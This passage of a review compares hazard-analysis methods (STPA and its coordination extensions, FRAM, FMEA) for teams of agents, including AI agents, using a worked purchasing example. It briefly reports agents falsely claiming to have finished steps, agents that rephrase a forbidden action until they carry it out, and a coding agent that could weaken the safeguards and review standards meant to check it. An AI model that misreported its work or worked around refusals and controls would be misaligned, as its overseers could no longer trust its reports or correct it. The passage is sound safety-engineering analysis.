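This is the exclusive-or pattern again. Basic STPA can express it because the context of a command may include what other controllers have done. For example, the analyst could write "Buyer A orders when Buyer B has already ordered". But in basic STPA the analyst considers commands largely one at a time, and none of the steps ensures that every combination is considered.

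Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, added steps to STPA for analysing how poor coordination leads to unsafe commands. The extension, STPA-Coordination, gives the analyst four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, emphasise that coordination is not the same as communication. The two Buyers could exchange messages and still both order if neither knew who had the final say. They could also coordinate without messages by ordering on alternate weeks.

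Johnson tested the extension on plans to fly uncrewed aircraft in military and civil operations and found hazardous coordination scenarios that added to the official hazard analysis. A companion method for investigating accidents also had advantages over the official reports on a 2003 friendly-fire incident in Iraq involving a Patriot missile.

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA to combinations of commands. The extended method, STPA-Teaming, covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. With the two Buyers, a gap occurs when neither orders and an overlap when both do. A transfer could fail if Buyer A hands the job to Buyer B but Buyer B has not yet noticed.

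The method starts from a table of command combinations. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) illustrates this with two controllers that can each give two commands. Each command is either given or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Further rows compare timing, such as whether one controller starts its action before the other has finished. Even without timing, three controllers with three commands each have 512 combinations, and five such controllers have 32,768.

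To keep the number manageable, Kopeikin uses an algorithm based on abstraction, which also automates part of the search. Suppose five Buyers can each order, cancel or return goods. An analyst could first treat them as one team and ask only whether anybody gives each command, which leaves eight cases. The case in which nobody orders is enough to find the gap that causes a shortage. The overlap doesn't show up at this level, because "somebody orders" covers both one Buyer and five, so the analyst has to look at individual Buyers, but only for the order command.

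The timing rows in the published example compare two controllers at a time, so a hazard that depends on the order in which three agents act could need additional analysis.

Kopeikin and colleagues also describe nine patterns of collaboration, such as shared authority and teams whose membership changes. They looked for these patterns in 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. Designs not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use, although the sample was not representative. Teams of AI agents can have the same features. For example, an agent that launches helpers changes its team's membership during the work.

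Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a team of piloted and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not found. Bishop (2024), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, applied the method to an early design for laser links between aircraft and found that communication could be lost through poor coordination as well as through faults in single components. These results are encouraging, but Leveson supervised all three theses, and a second analysis by almost any method might find something new.

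### Uses on AI systems and agents

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA to the scenario in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, by Korbak and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and AI control means measures to prevent harm even if an AI system tries to cause it. The 2025 paper derives a list of unsafe control actions and works out loss scenarios for some of them. This shows that analysts can carry out the steps of STPA on an AI system, at least on paper.

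Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, argue for a similar change of focus without carrying out an STPA. They observe that critical systems have long relied on people who make mistakes, and that engineers manage this partly by designing the system around those people. They propose doing the same for generative AI agents, instead of relying only on better training.

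Several weaknesses that Bellay and colleagues describe would fit into loss scenarios. An agent overloaded with information may lose track of an earlier safety instruction, which could explain why a Buyer ignores a refusal. Another may report completing five steps when it carried out only the first and the last, which gives its supervisor false feedback. An agent may reject a forbidden action at first, rephrase it several times and eventually carry it out. Their suggested remedies include limiting what an agent can send and receive, and checking the likely consequences of a whole plan before the agent acts.

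The most detailed application concerns drones and their human operators, not language-model agents. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker et al., 2026) applies STPA-Coordination to a Norwegian training course. Operators managed up to three partly autonomous drones and switched between two roles, directing the mission and handling the vehicles. The researchers used voice logs, system messages and observers' notes, and focused on two practice sessions held on the same day.

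The operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a colleague's suggestion, especially when they were switching roles, and this delayed their work. Frequent alerts caused them to miss information. They were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritize and whether a drone would continue its task. Stensrud and colleagues recommended that the control screen show who has authority to give commands and that training include more practice with changing situations.

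Language-model agents could easily confuse orders and suggestions too, since both may reach them as ordinary text. But the drone study is limited evidence that the method can discover problems, because observers had already noticed coordination trouble and the researchers chose STPA-Coordination for that reason. They did not test whether their recommendations made later flights safer. The two studies of AI systems also did not measure whether a working team of agents failed less often after an STPA analysis.

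### Missing probabilities

STPA provides no probabilities that an owner could use to decide which scenarios to fix first. Leveson and Thomas argue that such probabilities are often unreliable, because software and people do not fail at random the way a worn part does. In one example they cite, the manufacturer of an aircraft battery expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. They have also seen engineers on real projects dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely even though STPA had identified plausible ways for them to occur. They propose ranking scenarios by the severity of the resulting losses instead.

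This reply is less convincing for AI agents that do the same job thousands of times. Lin and colleagues could measure how often agents gave wrong answers, and the purchasing company could test how often its Auditor approves an oversized order. The reply is stronger for rare situations, or when the company has just replaced an agent's language model and earlier measurements may no longer apply. The owner can combine the two approaches by using STPA scenarios to choose what to test. Leveson and Thomas list test cases among the uses of STPA results.

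### Loops, diagrams and analysts

STPA does not show whether a loop is stable. An analyst can write a scenario in which stock figures arrive late, but needs the earlier calculation to learn how much delay the loop can tolerate. Leveson and Thomas treat badly tuned controllers as having an incorrect model of how the process responds. They say that a control structure is not a simulation, though engineers can use the requirements from STPA to build a simulation. STPA can therefore indicate which loops need a stability calculation.

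The results also depend on what the analyst includes in the control structure. If the Forecaster and the Auditor run on the same language model, that model has no natural place in the structure because it is neither a command nor feedback. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge a similar gap for physical systems, where the drawing usually omits relationships such as fire spreading between neighbouring parts. An analyst may still find a common cause when writing scenarios. In the battery incidents, for example, the malfunction also cut power to the equipment that should have kept smoke out of the cabin. Asking what each safeguard needs to work could reveal such a dependence, and could also lead an analyst to the shared language model.

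Defenders of STPA answer that the drawing need not be perfect from the start, because analysts revise it as they find missing feedback. If they label a command as feedback by mistake, they will usually find the same problem one step later, when they examine what happens if the feedback is late or absent. This works for mislabelled arrows, but it doesn't help with an influence that nobody suspects.

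Even with a good drawing, STPA takes time and skill. Pennington and colleagues spent 54 hours using specialised software to model one case, a piloted aircraft with an uncrewed "loyal wingman". *FASR* notes that analysts still do most steps by hand, which is slow and prone to error, and introduces a tool that identifies unsafe control actions automatically. The formal scenarios that Thomas proposes make results more repeatable and have often revealed previously unknown flaws, but they add rules that take longer to teach.

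### When nobody is in control

STPA fits the Auditor and the Buyer well because one has authority over the other, but many agents have no such relationship. Leveson and Thomas define control as making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, usually with some supervision, and they say that merely influencing another component is not control. Analysts can draw horizontal arrows between equals, but the table of unsafe control actions has no row for an ordinary message. A group of agents may drift towards the majority opinion without any of them issuing a command.

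The extensions STPA-Coordination and STPA-Teaming can handle controllers of equal authority. But both concern controllers that make decisions about a shared process or depend on each other's decisions, so they suit the two Buyers better than a group that is only exchanging opinions.

STAMP uses "control" broadly, to include regulation, insurance, workplace culture and even self-interest. Leveson and Thomas give the example of airlines that each choose the best schedule for themselves. Without air traffic control, too many aircraft might try to land at the same airport at five o'clock. No airline controls another, so the remedy is to add a controller above them all.

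The same reasoning applies to the two booksellers whose programs drove the price of a book about flies above $23 million. Neither seller controlled the other, but an analyst could still state the constraint that prices must stay within a reasonable range and ask who was responsible for enforcing it. The sellers could have enforced it, or Amazon could have capped prices. The analyst could identify these repairs without learning how fast the price would rise or which multipliers would start the spiral. In the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, where no authority governs all the agents, the analyst might find the right constraint but no controller able to impose it on everyone.

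## FRAM: ordinary variation that combines

Safety engineers can also use FRAM, which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel first described in 2004, to analyse a group of agents without first asking who controls whom. The analyst describes the activities that make up a piece of work, how they depend on each other, and how much their results normally vary. The analyst then looks for harm that could arise when several ordinary variations coincide.

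FRAM originally stood for Functional Resonance Accident Model. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), a literature review that Hollnagel co-wrote, reports that early users changed the name because they regarded FRAM as a method rather than a model, and as useful for more than accidents. Most published applications are in aviation, with considerably fewer in healthcare.

In FRAM, control is only one of six aspects that an analyst may record about an activity, so FRAM isn't a control-loop method in the sense that STPA is. Control can be as loose as what colleagues expect, and an activity doesn't need a controller. An analyst can describe an ordinary message between equals as easily as a command.

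### Four principles

One of the four principles in Hollnagel's *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2018) is equivalence, the idea that success and failure have the same sources. For example, an Auditor that shortens its checks on busy days helps the purchasing company meet its supplier's deadline almost every week, but in a rare week the same habit lets a bad order through. Hollnagel therefore advises analysts to find out how work normally succeeds before they ask why it failed.

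The principle of approximate adjustments explains why such habits exist. Instructions never cover every situation, and time and information are limited, so people and organisations adjust their work as best they can, and the result is usually close enough. Hollnagel had people in mind, but Huang and colleagues also saw language-model agents work out their own roles when their instructions didn't make those roles clear.

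The third principle is that outcomes can be emergent. One activity seldom varies enough to cause harm by itself, or even to count as a failure, but several variations can combine to produce an unexpected and disproportionate outcome. Hollnagel calls such outcomes non-causal, which seems stronger than the method requires, because an analyst who knows the variations can often calculate their combined effect even though no part is broken.

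Functional resonance, the fourth principle, is Hollnagel's name for variations that reinforce each other until somebody notices the result. The name comes from physics, where small pushes at the right frequency can make a bridge swing violently. The comparison is loose, because a bridge needs many pushes, while in FRAM a few variations may cause harm by coinciding just once. The Buyer's orders, which swung further each time because of a two-week delay, are closer to physical resonance, but FRAM has no formula for the delay at which such swings begin to grow.

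### Describing the activities

The first step is to list the activities, which Hollnagel calls functions, and name each with a verb. The analyst then describes as many of the six aspects as seem relevant:

- **Input:** what the function transforms, or what starts it.
- **Output:** what it produces.
- **Precondition:** what must be true before it can begin.
- **Resource:** what it needs or uses up while it runs.
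- **Control:** what guides it, such as a plan or a rule.
- **Time:** when it must happen, or how long it may take.

Suppose the purchasing company's owner has ended the ordering spiral. The Recorder now logs sales and goods on their way as well as orders. The Forecaster subtracts the goods on their way from expected sales, so its estimate is the number of units the company needs to buy.

| Function | Input | Precondition | Resource | Control | Time | Output |
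|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast needs (Forecaster) | Weekly request | | Log | | Monday morning | Estimate |
| Propose an order (Buyer) | Estimate | | | Limit on the reserve | | Proposed order |
| Check the order (Auditor) | Proposed order | | Estimate, figure for warehouse space | Rules for refusal | Supplier's deadline | Approval or refusal |
| Place the order (Buyer) | Proposed order | Approval | | | Supplier's deadline | Order as placed |
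| Record the week (Recorder) | Order as placed | | Sales and delivery figures | | | Log |

The choice of aspect can change the analysis. Here the weekly request starts the Forecaster's work and the log is a Resource, so the Forecaster may go ahead with an old log. If the log were the Input, a late log would delay the estimate.

Every aspect must come from some function's output, and this requirement often reveals activities that nobody had listed. For example, somebody has to set the supplier's deadline, and something has to supply the sales figures. To keep the model from growing forever, the analyst treats such activities as background functions, which supply what the others need and don't vary during the period under study. If one does vary, the analyst must describe it in full.

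### Three ordinary variations

In the second step, the analyst describes how each output varies. Hollnagel's simple version rates an output's timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and its precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). These ratings depend on what the receiving function needs. An acceptable output is usable after some adjustment, while an imprecise one needs interpretation or checking, which takes time from other work.

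Suppose customers buy 1,000 units a week and 200 units are already on their way, so the company needs 800 more. Once the 200 units arrive, the warehouse will have room for another 1,050. If a delivery doesn't fit, the supplier's driver takes all of it back. The Buyer orders exactly what the Forecaster estimates.

The Forecaster sometimes overestimates sales by 10%. The log is sometimes an hour late on Monday, and the Forecaster then uses the previous log, which doesn't show the 200 units. The Auditor normally compares an order with both the estimate and the warehouse space, but when many orders are waiting, it checks only the estimate.

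| Sales forecast | Log | Check | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | On time | Full or quick | 800 | Fits |
| 10% high | On time | Full or quick | 900 | Fits |
| Accurate | Late | Full or quick | 1,000 | Fits |
| 10% high | Late | Full | 1,100 | Auditor refuses it |
| 10% high | Late | Quick | 1,100 | Auditor approves it, and it doesn't fit |

In the last row, each agent works as it does in many other weeks. The order is only 50 units too large for the warehouse, but the company loses the whole delivery and may run out of stock.

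The third step is to trace how variations affect each other. The late log amplifies the effect of the high forecast, because the Forecaster adds 200 units to an estimate that is already 100 too high. The full check damps both. Variations can also partly cancel. If the log is late in a week when the forecast is 10% low, the Buyer orders 900 units when it needs 800. With an accurate forecast and the same late log, it would have ordered 1,000.

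Only one of the eight combinations does harm, so the three variations have a joint effect on harm, as the three errors behind the oversized order did. But they have no joint effect on the size of the order, since the high forecast adds 100 units, the late log adds 200, and together they add 300. The joint effect on harm arises because the warehouse has a fixed limit and only the full check enforces it. Some functional resonance may therefore be simply a sum that crosses a threshold.

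In the fourth step, the analyst proposes ways to monitor and manage the variation. The Forecaster could wait up to two hours for the log, or the Auditor could always do a full check on orders above 1,000 units. The owner could also count the weeks in which a late log and a quick check coincide, since such weeks come before any lost delivery. Banning quick checks might be worse, because they allow urgent orders to meet the deadline. Hollnagel recommends encouraging variation that leads to good results as well as damping the harmful kind.

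### Why variations coincide

Suppose the forecast is 10% high in 20% of weeks, the log is late in 10%, and the Auditor does a quick check in 30%. If these happen independently, all three will coincide in 0.6% of weeks, or about once every three years.

Hollnagel argues, however, that functional resonance isn't purely random, because people respond to situations in fairly regular ways. A busy week might lead to an optimistic forecast, delay the log and leave the Auditor with a long queue. Suppose one week in ten is busy, and in those weeks the three variations have probabilities of 65%, 55% and 75%. In other weeks they have probabilities of 15%, 5% and 25%. The averages over all weeks are the same as before, but the three now coincide in about 2.9% of weeks, or three times in two years.

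The busy week is a common cause, and an analyst could add it to a coupling graph as an extra point. FRAM has no separate symbol for it, but Hollnagel tells analysts to consider working conditions as a source of variation. An analyst who asks when the Auditor does quick checks has a good chance of finding that the log tends to be late on the same days.

### Possible and active couplings

A FRAM model contains every coupling that the analyst considers possible, which Hollnagel calls potential couplings. Only some of them are active in any given situation. To examine functional resonance, the analyst creates an instantiation, a version of the model that includes only the couplings active in one situation. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), a guide from the UN's civil aviation agency, compares instantiations to the frames of a film.

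In the week of the lost delivery, two potential couplings are inactive. The new log doesn't reach the Forecaster in time, and the Auditor doesn't use the figure for warehouse space. The owner could see both safeguards in the complete model and wrongly conclude that the company is protected. The review by Patriarca and colleagues summarises a study that found a comparable gap in the 2006 collision between a Boeing 737 and a business jet over the Amazon. The study concluded that, with only normal variation, air traffic control had failed to close the loops for monitoring the flights.

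Instantiations also determine the order of events. The Recorder works after the Forecaster in one week but before the Forecaster works in the next, so neither always comes first. To follow a feedback loop, the analyst has to work through several instantiations and carry the results of each into the next.

A coupling graph could represent the same situations if it had rules for switching links on and off. FRAM's advantage is that it prompts the analyst to ask which links are active. It does not help with couplings the analyst never listed, although interviews and observation may reveal some that official diagrams omit.

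### Does FRAM escape pairs?

Hollnagel insists that a FRAM model is not a graph or network model. The lines represent possible dependencies, not fixed routes, and an Input may start a function without determining how well that function performs. Analysts can't draw lines in the FRAM Model Visualiser, the software most of them use. It adds a line wherever the output of one function has the same name as an aspect of another.

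Each of those lines still joins one output to one aspect of one other function. An output can go to several functions, and a function can depend on many outputs, but no line joins three functions. The drawing is therefore pairwise, with labels showing each output's role. Hollnagel acknowledges that if the analyst describes only Inputs and Outputs, the result is an ordinary flow chart or network diagram.

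The labels don't determine how a function responds when several of its aspects vary. In the purchasing example, the drawing shows that the Auditor needs both the estimate and the figure for warehouse space, but not that a missing space figure is harmless unless the estimate is far too high. The basic method leaves that rule to the analyst's judgment.

Joint effects therefore enter a FRAM analysis when the analyst considers several varying inputs together. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) raises the question of how such inputs combine for an AI coding agent. Hollnagel suggests starting with functions that have many couplings. In a healthcare example, checking a patient's identity depends on five outputs from other functions and affects three more functions. An analyst who went back to checking couplings one at a time would find nothing wrong in the week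 of the lost delivery.

### Scoring each coupling

Basic FRAM produces descriptions, not numbers. Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017), in *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)*, give each coupling a score:

score = timing × precision × timing factor × precision factor × scenario factor

Timing is scored from 1 for an output that arrives on time to 4 for one that never arrives, and precision from 1 for a precise output to 4 for a wrong one. Each of the next two factors is 2 if the coupling amplifies variation, 1 if it has no effect and 0.5 if it damps variation. The scenario factor is at least 1 and rises with conditions such as a tired controller or a blackout. Because outputs vary, the Monte Carlo step draws the timing and precision scores at random many times.

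Patriarca and colleagues applied this to runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway at the wrong time. They got the scores and factors from three experts, and called a coupling critical if its score exceeded 24 in more than 5% of 1,000 draws. An output that is late (3) but acceptable (2), with one amplifying factor (2) and a scenario factor of 2, would score exactly 24.

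One coupling carries clarified instructions from the conversation between pilot and controller to the start of the pilot's runway crossing. In the mildest of six scenarios, the coupling's score never exceeded 24. In the worst, which combined a controller in poor condition with a major disruption, the score exceeded 24 in 77% of draws. In the four scenarios between them, it exceeded 24 in 27.5% of draws. The researchers recommended monitoring whether controllers and pilots use standard phrases and full call signs.

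These percentages measure how often a product of expert ratings exceeds a chosen limit, not how likely an accident is. Patriarca and colleagues say that real data could help validate the method.

The formula is also pairwise, since each score depends on one sender, one receiver and the scenario. No step combines the scores of several couplings that feed the same function. The researchers look for resonance by finding chains of at least three functions joined by critical couplings. This wouldn't find the lost delivery, because its couplings score too low. The slightly high estimate would score 1 × 2 = 2, the late but accurate log 3 × 1 = 3, and the quick approval 1 × 2 = 2. Even if every coupling amplified variation in both timing and precision, the scores would be only 8, 12 and 8 in ordinary conditions.

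*Quantify resilience enhancement of UTS through exploiting connect community* (2017) uses observations instead of expert ratings. It compares how much a function's output deviates with how much its input deviates. If the output deviates at least as much as the input, the function has not damped the variation. This method also considers only one pair of functions at a time, and a busy week could make both deviate even if neither affected the other.

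### Equations that combine inputs

Hill and Slater (2024), in *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, describe a more flexible extension of the FRAM Model Visualiser. The analyst gives each function named values and equations that calculate new values from those arriving at the function's aspects. The results then pass to the next functions.

Their first example is a kettle. One function supplies 1,000 grams of water at 20°C, another supplies 1,000 watts of power, and a third sets the heating time to 300 seconds. The function that boils the water calculates

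temperature = 20 + (1,000 × 300) / (1,000 × 4.184) = 91.7°C

where 4.184 is the energy in joules that heats a gram of water by one degree. With twice as much water, the result is 55.85°C and the tea is weak.

The equation uses several inputs, so it can represent joint effects. Halving the heating time lowers the temperature by about 36 degrees with one litre of water but by only 18 degrees with two, so the effect of time depends on the amount of water. An analyst could use the same software to reproduce the purchasing table, with one equation for the size of the order and a condition for whether the Auditor looks at the warehouse space. The drawing would still consist of lines between pairs of functions.

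The software runs a model in cycles. By default, a function waits until all its aspects are present, so a run can reveal activities that would wait for each other forever. For example, if an analyst described the Buyer's work as a single function that needs the Auditor's approval before it produces anything, the Auditor would wait for a proposed order while the Buyer waited for approval. The table of functions avoids this deadlock by separating the proposed order from the placed order. The analyst can also repeat the cycles and use the equations to follow a feedback loop, such as the ordering spiral, from week to week.

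Hill and Slater report that a FRAM model of a Formula 1 tyre change done by the official rules predicted an average of about 2.5 seconds, but some teams needed only 1.8. Videos showed that members of the fastest crews anticipated each other, moving their wheel guns towards the car before it had stopped and releasing it before the jack was fully down. In one race, this early release broke a mechanic's leg. After a rule change added interlocks and monitoring, times returned to nearly 2.5 seconds.

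The case illustrates the first principle well, since the same shortcuts produced both the record times and the injury. Hill and Slater treat the accident as confirming their analysis, but it is weak evidence for the equations because the model predicted a normal duration and did not predict which combination of shortcuts would hurt somebody.

The extension also depends on knowing the right equation. The physics of a kettle is simple, but nobody has a formula for how an Auditor that runs on a language model will respond to a late log, a long queue and an inflated estimate. An analyst would have to test the agent under these conditions, separately and together, before the software could calculate the consequences for the rest of the company.

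### Observation, judgment and large models

Hollnagel considers the people who do the work the best source of information about it. Interviewers should ask about daily routines, such as what people do when information is missing, rather than about failures. These questions help separate work as people do it from work as managers imagine it. More than half of the studies that Patriarca and colleagues reviewed used at least three kinds of sources, but about 30% used only one. The studies used manuals and procedures about as often as interviews and observation. An analyst who read only the purchasing company's instructions might never learn about the quick checks.

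AI agents make this easier and harder. A company can keep every message and tool call, and can run the same week many times in a test copy of the system. But Bellay and colleagues warn that agents may report steps they never carried out, so the company can't rely on an agent's own account of its routines. Logs and repeated runs would have to replace most of the interviews.

ICAO considers FRAM better suited to systems already in operation than to those still at the concept stage. It also warns that the method takes a lot of time, requires detailed information, and produces diagrams that need explanation.

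Different analysts may also get different results, because they choose the functions, decide how much variation is normal and imagine which variations might coincide. *Strengths & Weaknesses*, a page on the official FRAM website, says the method "requires imagination" and is meant to guide an analysis, not automate it. The basic method has no agreed numerical scale for variation that would help settle disagreements.

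There are soon too many combinations for anyone to imagine each one. With four possible timings and three levels of precision, each output has 12 states. A function that depends on three outputs can face 1,728 combinations, and one that depends on five can face 248,832. Large diagrams are also hard to read. *Conceptualization of a functional random walker for the analysis of socio-technical systems* (Patriarca, Simone and colleagues, 2024) develops a computer analysis partly because cluttered pictures of instantiations can hide important information.

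### When the technology varies

FRAM has default assumptions about how functions vary. Human functions vary often and by a lot, while organisational functions change slowly but can change greatly. Technology is assumed not to vary significantly under normal operating conditions, because engineers design it to be predictable. Hollnagel lists an "intelligent" assistant as an example of technology, although he allows analysts to drop the assumption when they have reason to.

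Language-model agents give analysts a reason not to assume by default that functions are stable. In Long and colleagues' supply chain game, the agents' orders differed between runs even though customers bought the same amounts. An analyst who kept the default for all five functions in the purchasing company would find no variation to combine.

Treating the agents as human functions would be better, but still inaccurate. Agents that run on the same model often make the same mistakes, more so than people do. An agent's behavior can also change suddenly when the company replaces its language model, so the model shouldn't automatically count as a stable background function.

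Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino already assign variation to each function individually rather than by type of function. The company could measure each AI agent's variation by repeating the same task, then changing the wording, the workload or the age of the log. It would need to record the agents' results together, because separate averages for the Forecaster, the Recorder and the Auditor wouldn't show how often all three vary in the same week.

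## What comparisons of the methods show

STPA starts from commands and FRAM from ordinary variation, so they should reveal different problems in the same system. In the 2026 workshop paper *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied both to one case, a company that develops AI and lets a coding agent change the company's software. They also used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which finds gaps in an early description of how a system should work.

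### Three methods on one coding agent

The company is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues assembled from AI developers' published safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards (documents that describe a model and its tests), and from laws in California and the EU. They assumed the company already monitors the agent, restricts its access and has people review its code. They then looked for ways people could still lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

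STECA requires a document that explains who controls what. Developers don't publish one, so the researchers compiled one from the same sources and found it incomplete or inconsistent on about 50 points. Some responsibilities had no owner. For example, the sources mention assessments of catastrophic risk and a power to pause or restrict the AI, but name nobody in charge of either. They describe access controls, but not who updates the policies behind them. They also name an officer who can expand the agent's use, but nobody who can reduce it. Real companies may have people in all these roles without disclosing it.

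The STPA control structure contained a safety team, the software engineers and the agent, with the company's code as the process under control. One unsafe control action was commanding the agent to stop only after it had produced something harmful. This could happen without any component failing, either because the safety team saw the problem at once but had to follow a slow procedure, or because the warning took too long to reach the team.

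The FRAM model has six functions. One of them sets the policies, permissions and alert thresholds for the others, including the developers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors. Over months, exceptions accumulate, and the amount of code grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, so the safeguards weaken together.

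Suppose a harmful change gets through only if three independent checks all miss it, and each check misses 10% of such changes. Then 1 in 1,000 gets through. Doubling one check's miss rate raises this to 2 in 1,000, while doubling all three raises it to 8 in 1,000.

The FRAM analysis also included a feedback loop in which the agent writes code, people accept it, and the agent later reads it as a guide to how new code should look. The tests and documentation also gradually come to reflect the agent's judgment. If the agent keeps making the same kind of mistake, that mistake can become part of the standard reviewers use to check its work.

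A graph of messages between agents would miss this loop unless the analyst added a point for the code. To capture the drift, the graph would need a point for the company's policies and a rule that lets link strengths change, since fixed strengths can't represent safeguards that weaken over time. The drift is easy to overlook even in FRAM. Carlucci and colleagues treated policy-setting as a background function that stays stable during one coding task, and the drift appears only over a much longer period.

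The results of the three analyses fit together well, but they are not independent confirmation of each other, because the same team carried out all three and based its FRAM functions on its STPA control structure. The STECA analysis found that the sources name nobody who maintains the policies, and the FRAM analysis suggested what could happen if nobody does. The STPA analysis raised the possibility that the agent might influence the standards for judging it, and the FRAM analysis described how this could happen through ordinary work.

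Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents, although FRAM calls for observation of real work. They did not confirm that any of the hazards occur, and they did not rank them because they had no data on frequency or severity. For STPA, they used a language model to propose scenarios and a separate copy to group them. They also used a model to suggest couplings and patterns for FRAM. The researchers warn that this help may have skewed which possibilities they considered. They dropped two FRAM patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the company's safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. They also note that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls.

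### The same system, two analysts

In *Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM* (Demmer, Tecklenburg and colleagues, 2025), one researcher used STPA and another independently used FRAM on the same published model of a shared natural resource, and they compared their analyses only afterwards. In the model, users pay fees to harvest the resource, and providers spend money on infrastructure, such as roads or canals, that makes harvesting easier.

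The STPA analyst found three control loops and a possible spiral, in which poor infrastructure lowers harvests, users and providers lose interest, and the infrastructure gets worse. The FRAM analyst first had to put the activities in order, because the original model described how the parties depend on each other but not who acts when. This analyst then considered the effects of an increase and a decrease in each activity. For example, stronger political will could speed up access to the resource, while weaker will could delay or end the project.

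Demmer and colleagues concluded that FRAM and STPA led to similar views of the main problems and that neither method was better overall. They were particularly interested in delay, which neither diagram showed. The FRAM software required the analyst to decide what happens when an activity has to wait. The researchers thought that STPA left delays largely to the analyst's expertise. This criticism seems too harsh, because a command that comes too early or too late is one of STPA's four standard types of unsafe control action.

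They also summarise comparisons of FRAM with STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, on real accidents. In a study of coal mine incidents, STAMP gave a more comprehensive analysis than FRAM, but its diagrams were harder to understand. Studies of a refinery accident and the loss of a submarine found that STAMP focused on the hierarchy of control, while FRAM gave a broader view of later effects.

McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, scored four methods against a benchmark analysis. Four analysts each applied one method to the same hypothetical workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate (the share of the benchmark's risks that the analyst found), the second-lowest rate of false alarms, and the best overall score, ahead of FRAM, EAST Broken Links and Net-HARMS. But because only one analyst used each method,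 STPA's higher score may be due to the analyst's skill rather than the method.

### STPA and a method based on failing parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a much older method. An analyst lists the parts of a system, asks how each could fail and works out what would follow. The analyst can also rate each failure's severity, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it, then multiply the ratings to decide what to fix first.

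*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes automatically if they don't react. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. Another, who had not reviewed those results, then used FMEA with the same documents. The FMEA analysis identified 21 hazards and the STPA analysis 22. After the researchers matched the two lists, 30 distinct hazards remained. By their rough estimate, both analyses took about the same time.

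Only the STPA list included unwanted braking caused by a false signal, and only the FMEA list included an attacker who imitates a sensor. The STPA analyst described causes in more detail, especially messages that arrive late or not at all. Neither analyst found hazards from human error, perhaps because the driver plays little part in how the system works.

Leveson and Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* that in all of the many evaluations comparing STPA with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found, and many more. The braking study is hard to reconcile with this, since eight of the FMEA hazards had no match on the STPA list. The study used an earlier version of STPA with fewer steps, and a different STPA analyst might have found some of the eight. Still, it suggests that a company adopting STPA should keep its existing FMEA. *A novel STPA approach to software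 safety and security* cites similar advice from a study of mobile robots, which rated STPA above an older method but recommended using both.

### When people repeat an analysis

If two analysts get different results from the same method, an apparent difference between methods may be due to the analysts who used them. Researchers therefore test whether an analyst gets the same results twice, whether different analysts agree, and whether their results match an expert's.

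*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) evaluated STPA, EAST Broken Links and Net-HARMS. Participants applied the methods on two occasions, and the researchers compared the results with each other and with a reference analysis. Participants identified the most risks with STPA. For all three methods, participants' results agreed only weakly to moderately with their own earlier results and with the reference, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

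A related project tested AcciMap, AcciNet and CAST, three methods for explaining past accidents. CAST is based on STAMP. Hulme and Stanton's *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* reports on 30 expert analysts, whose work took 180 hours and allowed 360 comparisons. Agreement was again weak to moderate, but analysts agreed with each other significantly more when they used CAST than when they used either of the other methods. This is encouraging but only indirect evidence for STPA, which is also based on STAMP. Hulme's *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* compared the three methods with an expert analysis. All of them achieved only moderate results, which the paper calls unsatisfactory.

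None of these tests included FRAM. Demmer and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different FRAM models of the same system, because the method has no standard way to collect data.

In STPA, much of the variation probably starts with the control structure, since every later step depends on it. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) might reduce this variation for software that adjusts itself while running, by giving analysts fixed steps for drawing the control structure and a minimum set of unsafe commands and causes to consider. The researchers found the steps helpful in their own work but did not test whether several analysts using them would agree. A similar template for teams of AI agents could at least ensure that every analyst asks about shared models, shared files and the age of each message.

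Combining several people's work is another option. In the test by Dallat and colleagues, individual participants using Net-HARMS did poorly against an expert analysis, but their pooled results did well. If three analysts each find half of the risks, and their misses are independent, together they will find 87.5%. In practice, they will probably miss some of the same risks and so find fewer. Several copies of one language model would be a poor substitute for several analysts, because the copies are likely to miss the same risks.

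### Why a longer list may not be better

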